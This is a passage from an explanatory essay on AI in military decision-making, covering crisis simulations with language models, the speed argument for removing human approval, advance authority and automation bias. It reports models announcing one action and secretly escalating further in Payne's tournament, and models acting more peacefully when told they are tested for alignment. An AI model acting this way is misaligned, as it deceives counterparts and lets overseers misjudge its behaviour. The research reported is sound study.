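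This is the algorithmic monoculture that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn about, and they argue that it also reduces the variety of thinking in a force that helps people notice deception. A headquarters can warn the others that the fishing fleet looks odd only if its software or officers assess the fleet differently from theirs.

Models bought from several companies may still share weaknesses. The attacker built to beat KataGo also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any further training. Those rates are low, but a player that weak should have won almost no games. When a human expert used the trap deliberately, it worked against Leela Zero even at a setting normally far beyond human ability. Different teams built these programs but trained them in much the same way, by having each play against itself. Tseng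 and colleagues suspect that this shared method causes the flaw, since changing the type of network didn't remove it. Language models from rival companies also learn from much of the same text, so a force that wants independent second opinions would have to test whether its models fail on the same cases.

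## How do language models behave in simulated crises?

Unlike poker, where players can be compared by their chips, a crisis between governments has no single measure of success, because a leader may want to win the dispute, avoid a war and keep her allies all at once. Researchers who put language models in charge of imaginary governments therefore mostly record what the models tend to choose and how easily those choices change.

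Suppose a researcher turns the drifting ship into a simulation. One model plays the government that owns the ship, and another plays the neighbor whose boats are approaching. Each gets a description of its country, its forces and its aims. On each turn it either picks from a menu (protest, send more boats, fire warning shots, sink a vessel) or writes its orders as free text. A program or another language model works out the results, and both players read them before the next turn. Afterward the researcher scores the actions on an escalation scale, which might run from concessions to nuclear war. A menu makes scoring easy but leaves out whatever the designer didn't think of. Free text allows any answer, but someone has to judge whether two differently worded answers amount to the same decision.

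### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of interaction between eight invented countries, all run by the same model. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The prompt stated that the models' actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

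The team tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most of them escalated, even in a scenario that began without any conflict. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict, countries entered arms races, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. Some of the reasons in the models' output were about deterrence or the advantage of striking first. The team didn't run the same game with people, so the results couldn't show whether a human government would have escalated less.

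*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The players first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon, then chose a response after it misfired and caused casualties among the militia crews. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of experts facing the same choices.

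GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick out targets. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on the Chinese vessels more often than the other two models, and did so even more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation last.

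The simulated experts barely argued with one another. Telling the model that they were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their choices. This is a problem for a staff that wants a model to play an enemy general, because the model would behave much the same way whatever intelligence the staff gave it about him.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) tested five models that answered in free text and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The answers differed much more than changes in synonyms or sentence structure would explain. Rewording the prompt could change the decision, and so could running the same prompt again. The answers varied less when the prompt described a specific incident, probably because fewer responses made sense.

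### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament Payne ran at King's College London in which language models could lie to each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

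On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and itself, forecast the opponent's next move and announced an intention. It then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program sometimes moved it up by one to three steps to represent an accident, and told only that model.

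At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, the mildest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated its already extreme choice.

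| Model | Actions that matched the announcement | Average forecast error, in points | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 85 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 97 | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 149 | 25% | 38% |

Claude had announced its minor actions 84 percent of the time, but when it moved into the middle of the scale, where nuclear use begins, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust and then exploiting it. The models' private notes support the idea that they reasoned about their reputations. In one, Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait."

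The forecasts are harder to judge because the steps on the scale vary widely in size. An error of 85 points spans nearly all of conventional war at the bottom of the scale, but less than one step near the top.

The forecasts failed badly when GPT-5.2 changed its behavior. It was restrained when there was no deadline and lost every such game against the other models, but when there was one it escalated sharply as time ran out, and opponents that had learned to expect restraint were unprepared. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 kept doing less than it threatened and predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, and two of them threatened the player's state or regime with destruction. Payne acknowledges that the tournament can't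 fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

### What the games rewarded

The rules explain some of this behavior. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game immediately, and if the game reached a deadline, the side that was ahead won. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on therefore lost territory. The briefings also discouraged concessions. One warned that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Never conceding fit the rules and briefings, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence about what these models would advise elsewhere. The same incentives make it unsurprising that opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear moves.

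But the players didn't all behave alike under the same rules. In the scenario about wavering allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went further than stating that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In a 16-turn game of the same scenario, Claude and Gemini got as far as a threat to destroy major cities.

The list of actions offered to a model can also encourage violence. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to an air war among six unnamed countries and counted strikes on civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, ten times in each of three regions. Gemini chose at least one civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 16.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7 percent.

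The region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets, but two of the models hit sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or mixed-use site also rose as the war went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

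Strikes on purely civilian targets were a small part of what the models did. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes among the 252 actions in each run (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns). But the strikes were clustered, and Drinkall's averages imply that a run with any of them had about five. Of the 30 actions the models could choose from, 15 were attacks, including five on civilian sites. Drinkall accepts that so many attack options may have encouraged aggression. A model that chooses a hospital as a target from a list has still failed a simple legal test, but the result can't show how often it would propose that target if it weren't listed.

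### Asking one question many times

*The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games between models produce patterns too complex to reveal what drives a decision. It instead gives a model a short story about a possible military intervention and asks a question, then changes a few details and asks again. Several studies from the second half of 2026 also use single questions.

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which sells planning software to armed forces. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

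Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. In Payne's tournament, 95 percent of games included nuclear use, but that is a share of games rather than of individual choices. An average game there had two players and about 16 turns, so roughly 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. Differences in the scoring, the briefings, the opponent or the choice of models could explain the rest of the gap.

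The models chose to threaten nuclear force much more often than to use it. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers from Baidu's ERNIE and 23 percent from Zhipu's GLM. The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. On average, models advising North Korea chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the states' actual policies. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

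Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose "no escalation" most often but also recommended nuclear use most often.

### One sentence can change the answer

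Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down. The chance of success had the largest effect on the scores of 17 models without that sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. A model that seems peaceful in an obvious safety test may therefore be more willing to use force in a headquarters, where no such sentence appears.

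The language of the reasoning can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state whose opponent couldn't retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt demanded a win without mentioning civilians. With the two sides evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 percent of the time in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched 40 percent of the time in English. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while the same English prompt with an instruction to analyze in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37 percent.

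Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims and that the models absorbed this in training. Payne suggests something similar about English, since Cold War strategists often wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Both explanations are plausible, but AI companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check either idea.

Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. One was GPT-5.2, which had rarely used nuclear weapons in Payne's games when there was no deadline. Calling such a model a hawk or a dove means little without describing the question it was asked. Designers can also use this sensitivity to reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recommends simple measures, such as making a model's output less random or asking it to reflect before it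 acts.

### People escalate too

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American graduate students, using the same briefings and menus of actions from four crisis exercises. Three exercises dealt with tensions between states, and the fourth with a wildfire. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to 16 to 33 percent, about what random guessing would achieve, since each menu had three to six options. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation alone doesn't distinguish models from people. However, students are a poor substitute for a cabinet.

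Older research suggests that automation itself may contribute to escalation. Rivera and colleagues cite work by Emery, who found that heavily computerized wargames led to nuclear use more often than games with people in charge. Those programs came before language models, so training on internet text can't explain the result. Emery's explanation is that people in a realistic game feel how serious the decision is, while a program accounts only for the harms that someone entered.

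The people playing these exercises, however, know that nobody will die. A president with an hour to decide might be more cautious than an expert in a seminar room, or more frightened and quicker to strike. Models have no lives to lose, but their choices still depend on whether the prompt describes a test, a board game or a real crisis. The simulations are good evidence that models' choices are unstable, but they don't reliably show how often a model would recommend force in a real war.

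### Advice and delegated decisions

This instability does less damage when a commander is only asking for advice, because she can reject a wild answer. But she may not know how typical the answer is. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. A staff that asks once will probably not see that recommendation. An officer who wants it can ask five times, which gives him a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once, and could then present it as the AI's advice. A headquarters can guard against this by running each question many times and showing the commander all the results.

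A commander also needs to see the question her staff put to the model. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, one model's rate of nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points when the question included sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a large nuclear strike as an option. Otherwise, she may treat the model's answer as a second opinion when it partly reflects how her own staff described the crisis.

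The tone of a model's explanation is not a reliable guide to how severe its choice is. The models that Solopova and colleagues tested justified their choices mainly in terms of cooperation and stability, even as the choices became more severe. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 described the multiple nuclear strikes it ordered as "controlled".

If the software acts on its own, nobody compares the runs before one takes effect. Small risks add up over many decisions, and another state's software may respond to a mistake before either government notices it. Most nuclear powers have said people will control any nuclear launch, so this danger is more immediate for lesser steps, such as jamming a radar or firing on the militia boats. Rivera and colleagues add that advice can turn into delegation if officers get used to following it with little thought.

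Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each military system as its users will run it, because the instructions, documents and tools around a model can change its choices. For a system that acts on its own, those tests should include long games with deadlines, because GPT-5.2 looked restrained until time was running out.

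## Does the speed of war force people out of the loop?

In a fast war, an enemy may not leave a headquarters time to repeat its questions to a model or check the answers. Some officers and engineers conclude that war will push people out of the loop even if armed forces want to keep them there. They reason that the side with the faster decision cycle wins, and that a cycle that includes human approval can't be shorter than the time the approval takes. A rival may drop that step, they argue, and a force that keeps it will then lose.

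An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes this case in Boyd's terms. AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. The essay limits the argument to contests in which attackers can move much faster than defenders, and it would leave most decisions about planning, intelligence and logistics with people.

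James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of a war, and that any force that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. He pictures thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, and software agents that move drones from one target to another as losses mount. If one side slows down to let a person step in, he expects the other to shatter its forces at that moment.

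Lacey's argument depends on AI first becoming general, meaning that it can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. But he writes that a long delay would make little difference to planners, because AI trained specifically for war will come close enough. General intelligence is also an odd condition for an argument about speed. A ship's gun can already react faster than a sailor without general intelligence, and greater intelligence will not make a tanker sail faster. Generality affects how much of a war a commander could hand over to software, but whether she has to hand it over depends on how much time she has.

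### How much time is there?

Suppose a missile is flying toward the drifting ship at about 1 km per second, and the ship's radar first detects it at 30 km, 30 seconds before impact. Suppose also that the ship's interceptors fly at the same speed and must hit the missile at least 5 km away, and that the radar and software need 5 seconds to confirm the detection. The missile will be 5 km away after 25 seconds, and an interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there, so the ship must fire within 20 seconds of the first detection. After the 5 seconds of confirmation, the officer has 15 seconds to approve the shot.

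If the officer uses any of those 15 seconds to decide on the first shot, the ship loses its chance to fire a second after a miss. If the ship fires as soon as the software confirms the missile, the interceptor meets it 12.5 km out, 17.5 seconds after the first sighting. The crew then has 2.5 seconds to see whether the shot worked, which is just enough time to fire again. If each shot has a 70 percent chance of success and the shots fail independently, two shots raise the chance to 91 percent. The officer could fire two interceptors together instead, but that uses two every time, while firing the second only after a miss uses 1.3 on average.

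If ten missiles arrived together, she would have 1.5 seconds for each. She would have less than 5 seconds for a single missile flying at five times the speed of sound, the usual threshold for a hypersonic weapon.

Suppose she wants to send fighters against the battery that launched the missile. If their base is 600 km away and they fly at 900 km per hour, they need 40 minutes to arrive. The staffs at DASH-3 took about 19 minutes to write a course of action, and the software took less than one. If approval takes 5 minutes, using the software cuts the total from about 64 minutes to 46. Removing the officer's approval as well would save only 5 more minutes.

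Air forces plan campaigns in cycles of days. If a cycle lasts three days and the commander spends an hour on the plan, that hour is about 1 percent of the cycle.

| Task | Total time | Time for approval | What else takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | 30 seconds | Up to 15 seconds | Confirming the target, interceptor flight |
| Striking a missile battery | 46 minutes | 5 minutes | Mostly the flight |
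| One cycle of an air campaign | 3 days | 1 hour | Intelligence, repairs, fuel, ammunition, rest |

The figures are invented, but they show why the speed argument is strong for missile defense and weak for campaigns. Deciding faster helps a lot only when the decision takes up much of the total time. Lacey himself expects that both sides may lose all their drones and missiles before either wins, after which armies would have to fight on the ground. In that case, factories and stockpiles could matter more than software speed.

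Supply can be the limit in short fights too. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a drone defense panel where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, said that the officer on the ground worries less about the cost of each shot than about running out of interceptors. Hiatt wants people to be in the loop at first and eventually only to start the loop. His company sells drone defenses, so he has an interest in customers trusting them, but deciding faster would not help a battery that has run out of interceptors.

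The number of decisions can overwhelm people even when no single decision is urgent. An officer who spent ten seconds approving each drone in a swarm of 10,000 would need almost 28 hours. But in one of Lacey's examples, such a swarm has only ten targets, so the officer could spend a minute on each and finish in ten minutes before launch. She could not approve every change of target during the attack. A headquarters can also divide approvals among its staff. According to Vision of Humanity, US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Ten officers working in parallel could have spent 14 minutes on each.

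### Where software already acts first

Armed forces accepted long ago that the speed of missile attacks justifies automatic defenses. The Phalanx gun on many warships can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Patriot air-defense batteries on land also have an automatic mode. These are nominally human-on-the-loop systems, meaning that the crew supervises and can intervene, but an attack that lasts only seconds can leave the crew no time to do so.

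The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) generally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts systems that an operator supervises and that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption covers only systems that target objects, such as missiles, and not people.

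Automatic defense is easier to accept than automatic attack because the goal is explicit, the weapon protects a small area, and the crew can predict what sort of object would set it off. Shooting down a missile over the sea also gives the enemy less reason to escalate than striking its coast does.

Even here, handing over the decision is risky. JAPCC, NATO's air power research center, examined how command might work against hypersonic weapons and warned about "brittle" automation, which works until conditions pass some threshold and then fails suddenly. Its example is an uncrewed boat with seaweed fouling its propeller. The software keeps adding engine power to compensate, so the boat seems to be on schedule until the engine reaches its limit. JAPCC wants such software to show the operator that it is compensating and how fast the problem is growing. It also prefers that people approve actions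 rather than only have the power to veto them, except when there is almost no time left.

Cyber defense is the other common exception. The essay in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If software can write a repair in minutes, waiting a day for someone to review it leaves the network open to attack. But the clock measures the first attack anywhere, which may come long before anyone attacks a particular network. A bad repair can also shut down the system it was meant to protect, although defenders can often undo it, unlike a missile strike. The essay reasonably argues for different rules for reversible actions.

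US Army Cyber Command has become much faster without removing people. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that an AI agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, and that all such work still had a human in the loop (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). That is roughly a 90-fold gain in speed. The agents' teams checked in with people every day, and a board decided which tasks an agent might later do unsupervised. A daily check is far too slow to stop an intrusion in progress, but it adds little delay to work that lasts for days.

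### When the link goes dead

Sometimes a person can't approve an attack at all, because jamming has cut the radio link between the drone and its operator. The drone must then act by itself or abandon its mission. Suppose the officer sends an armed drone after one of the hostile boats and loses contact with the drone 40 km out. If it keeps chasing that boat, the software is carrying out her decision, but if it looks for another boat, the software is choosing the target.

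*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) draws the same line between guiding a weapon and choosing its target, and reports that by late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could pursue and strike a target without further human involvement once they had locked on to it. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and software could adjust a drone's path if the signal dropped. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* contrasts this with the Russian V2U, a drone that reportedly chooses its own targets, though that description comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s.

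An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the United States needs autonomous weapons for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific, where it could not count on reliable communications. Unreliable communications are often a better argument for autonomy than speed, because they affect slow weapons too. A drone that takes an hour to reach its target still can't receive permission to attack if its link is down. But missing an attack is sometimes acceptable, because an officer whose drone turns back has wasted a flight and can send another. She may lose a ship if the guns defending it have to wait for a signal that never arrives.

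### Authority granted in advance

The main reply to the speed argument is that a person can decide in advance. The officer guarding the drifting ship might order that from 18:00 to 20:00, within 10 km of the ship, her drones may ram uncrewed boats that approach at more than 20 knots. They must stop when the tug arrives, and they must break off if they detect anyone aboard a boat. The software can then react in a fraction of a second, even if it loses contact with her, within the limits she chose. The Department of Defense's directive similarly requires a weapon to stop or request operator input if it can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended.

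Software can narrow an officer's choice long before she approves a shot. Annett and Giordano therefore propose, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, building the commander's intent and limits into every step, as constraints and as weights that shift with the situation. They don't report a test of the design, and someone still has to translate "don't fire first" into something a program can apply.

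Even Lacey relies on authority granted in advance. In his future war, staff officers and AI work out a commander's intent that may run to tens of thousands of pages, and the software follows it until the war ends. He calls this humanity's last order. Humans still make decisions in his scenario, but they make nearly all of them before the fighting starts.

But orders go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a specific formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km per hour, each could have driven 10 km, so the swarm would have to search more than 300 square kilometers. If it attacks whatever tanks it finds there, it is no longer clear that the commander chose them. The officer's two-hour order around the ship can go out of date too, but the harm is narrowly limited.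 An order meant to last a whole war would have to cover what the software should do if the enemy offers a ceasefire on the second day.

Commanders already rely on mission command when their orders have to work in unexpected situations. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Cody Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, wants them to extend it to AI agents. He draws on his experience with dozens of agents that run on computers in his basement and search for underpriced hardware while he is away. He admits that these conditions differ from those on a battlefield. His experience shows that agents can pursue a goal for long periods without supervision, but no adversary is trying to deceive them with, for example, decoy boats.

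The analogy between AI systems and human subordinates fails in several places. A commander has to know what her subordinates can do, and AI abilities are uneven in ways that human abilities usually aren't. Nichols notes that one Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A commander could reasonably assume that an officer who can run a 30-hour operation can also do a routine ten-second task, but she can't assume this of an AI.

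Human subordinates are also accountable for what they do. An army can retrain, dismiss or punish a captain, and the captain knows it. Nichols points out that an AI agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, so all the accountability falls on the commander who sent it. Agents built from the same model can also fail together. Nichols would start by using agents for intelligence and cyber work, and would not let them use physical force.

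Human subordinates also observe unwritten limits. As Lacey says, old war plans didn't have to spell out every moral concern, because governments trusted commanders to act decently. Software needs those limits in the order or in its training, which creates a dilemma for anyone who uses mission command to justify autonomy. A drone that may only ram fast uncrewed boats inside a 10 km circle is predictable, but it has almost none of the initiative that mission command is supposed to allow. An agent that may interpret "keep the crew alive" as it sees fit does have that initiative, but the commander can't know in advance what she has authorized. Advance authority is therefore most convincing for narrow, short tasks, where the software least resembles a trusted captain.

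### Two fast forces facing each other

If both sides automate, each gives the other a reason to go faster. Natasha Bajema, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls this a possible "slippery slope" in C4ISRNET's *AI regulators fear getting drowned out by hype of wars* (2024), because faster fighting increases the incentive to delegate even more to machines. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Competition can push armed forces to take people out of the loop even if they would rather not.

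That pressure depends partly on what each side believes about the other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that companies selling military AI may exaggerate the threat, and that talk of a race may be more rhetoric than reality. The V2U suggests that the threat is real for small weapons. But it provides little evidence about whether any government would let software run a campaign, and Lacey's argument depends on a rival that would.

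Automated forces could also start a war that neither government wanted. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND described a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. They also expected machines to be worse than people at reading signals from an opponent trying to de-escalate. One wargame can't show how often this would happen.

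Suppose each side responds to the other's last action with one that is 50% stronger. After ten replies, the actions are about 58 times as strong as the first. If software on both sides replies within a second, this takes at most ten seconds. If one side stays fully automated but an officer on the other spends ten minutes on each of her five replies, the exchange takes about 50 minutes, which gives the two governments time to talk. But if she approves every reply the software suggests, the fighting still reaches the same level, just more slowly.

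This calculation assumes that the other side waits for her reply. An enemy that has already decided to attack won't wait, and it can use her ten minutes to attack without return fire. The delay still helps if the war started by accident, but in the first minutes she may not know whether it did.

Financial markets have faced a similar problem. On May 6, 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones share index down by about 9 percent within minutes. Exchanges later added "circuit breakers" that pause trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, proposes a military equivalent, a treaty requiring every side's systems to scale back attacks when a measure of escalation, such as the number of fighters or fronts, rises too quickly. Brown, Gould and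 Hamilton acknowledge the main difficulty, that nobody can halt a battle for all sides the way an exchange can halt trading. An aggressor could also stay just below the threshold and still take what it wanted. Each side would also have to trust that the other's breaker worked, when trust between them would be at its lowest.

A government might want its opponents to know that nobody can stop its automated weapons from firing. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If the American ships blockading Cuba had fired automatically on any vessel that crossed the line, and the Soviets had known it, the Soviets alone would have had to choose between peace and war. But they might have thought the Americans were bluffing, since a captain can't easily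 prove that he has given up control. If they had then crossed the line and the threat was real, the ships would have fired.

Lacey wants a human, the president, to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. He also wants systems that can defend themselves without permission once an enemy attacks, and in his scenario they launch massive attacks on enemy systems within seconds. Software then has to judge whether an attack has begun. If it mistakes a false alarm for an attack, it will start a war without the president's approval.

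Governments can reduce the need for speed in other ways. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the effect of AI on stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A state that is sure its submarines will survive doesn't have to answer a warning within minutes. The same reasoning applies to smaller forces. A radar aircraft that spotted the missile at 60 km instead of 30 would give the ship another 30 seconds, and spreading forces out would limit the damage from any one missile that got through.

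A force can also separate interception from retaliation. The ship's guns may need to fire at the missile immediately, but the battery that launched it is 40 minutes away by fighter, and the officer can use some of that time to find out whether the launch was intentional.

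## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Extra time helps the officer only if she uses it to look for the machine's mistakes, and people don't always do that. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when the screen labels a fishing boat hostile and the officer approves the shot. In an error of omission, she does nothing because no alarm sounded, even though she could have seen the attacking boat from the bridge.

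A human in the loop can add errors as well as remove them, because people also reject good advice from machines, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

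### Advice about airplanes

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right.

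Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed about 20 percent of their answers, those with somewhat more background changed 25 percent, and those with the most changed 16 percent. People who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answer to match the AI's more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score.

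Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. The pattern in their results fits that conclusion, but the figures include cases where people changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how readily people follow an AI rather than how often it misleads them. Background in AI also explained only a small part of the differences between people.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first experiment who were about the same age and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where a careful look could find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9 percent for the others. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 percent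 for cadets and 18.2 percent for the others.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, according to Kahn and colleagues, but this figure is probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in four of the nine versions of the test, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those trials did not reject the AI's advice.

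The cadets' resistance to bad advice is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. Their education may have helped, since West Point teaches its students about AI. They followed extensively tested advisers nearly twice as often as untested ones, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between them. But the cadets took the test in 2025 and the comparison group took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent right in practice, while the comparison group got 52 percent, which is close to chance. The adjusted figures account for practice scores and general background in AI, but not for every other difference between the groups.

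The test was also easier for reviewers than work in a headquarters would be. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer usually sees the software's recommendation first. They checked ten pictures rather than hundreds, and the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

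### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs enough time, some information that didn't come from the machine, the skill to interpret it and the power to refuse. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had some of each. On September 26, 1983, he was on duty at a command center near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

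Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and that ground radar had detected nothing. He also said he was far from certain. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war is a guess, because he had no authority to launch missiles and the leaders above him might also have waited for radar confirmation. Skepticism alone isn't enough, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right that night but would also have dismissed the warning of a real attack, with disastrous results.

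On March 23, 2003, during the Iraq War, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that normally relied on the automatic settings.

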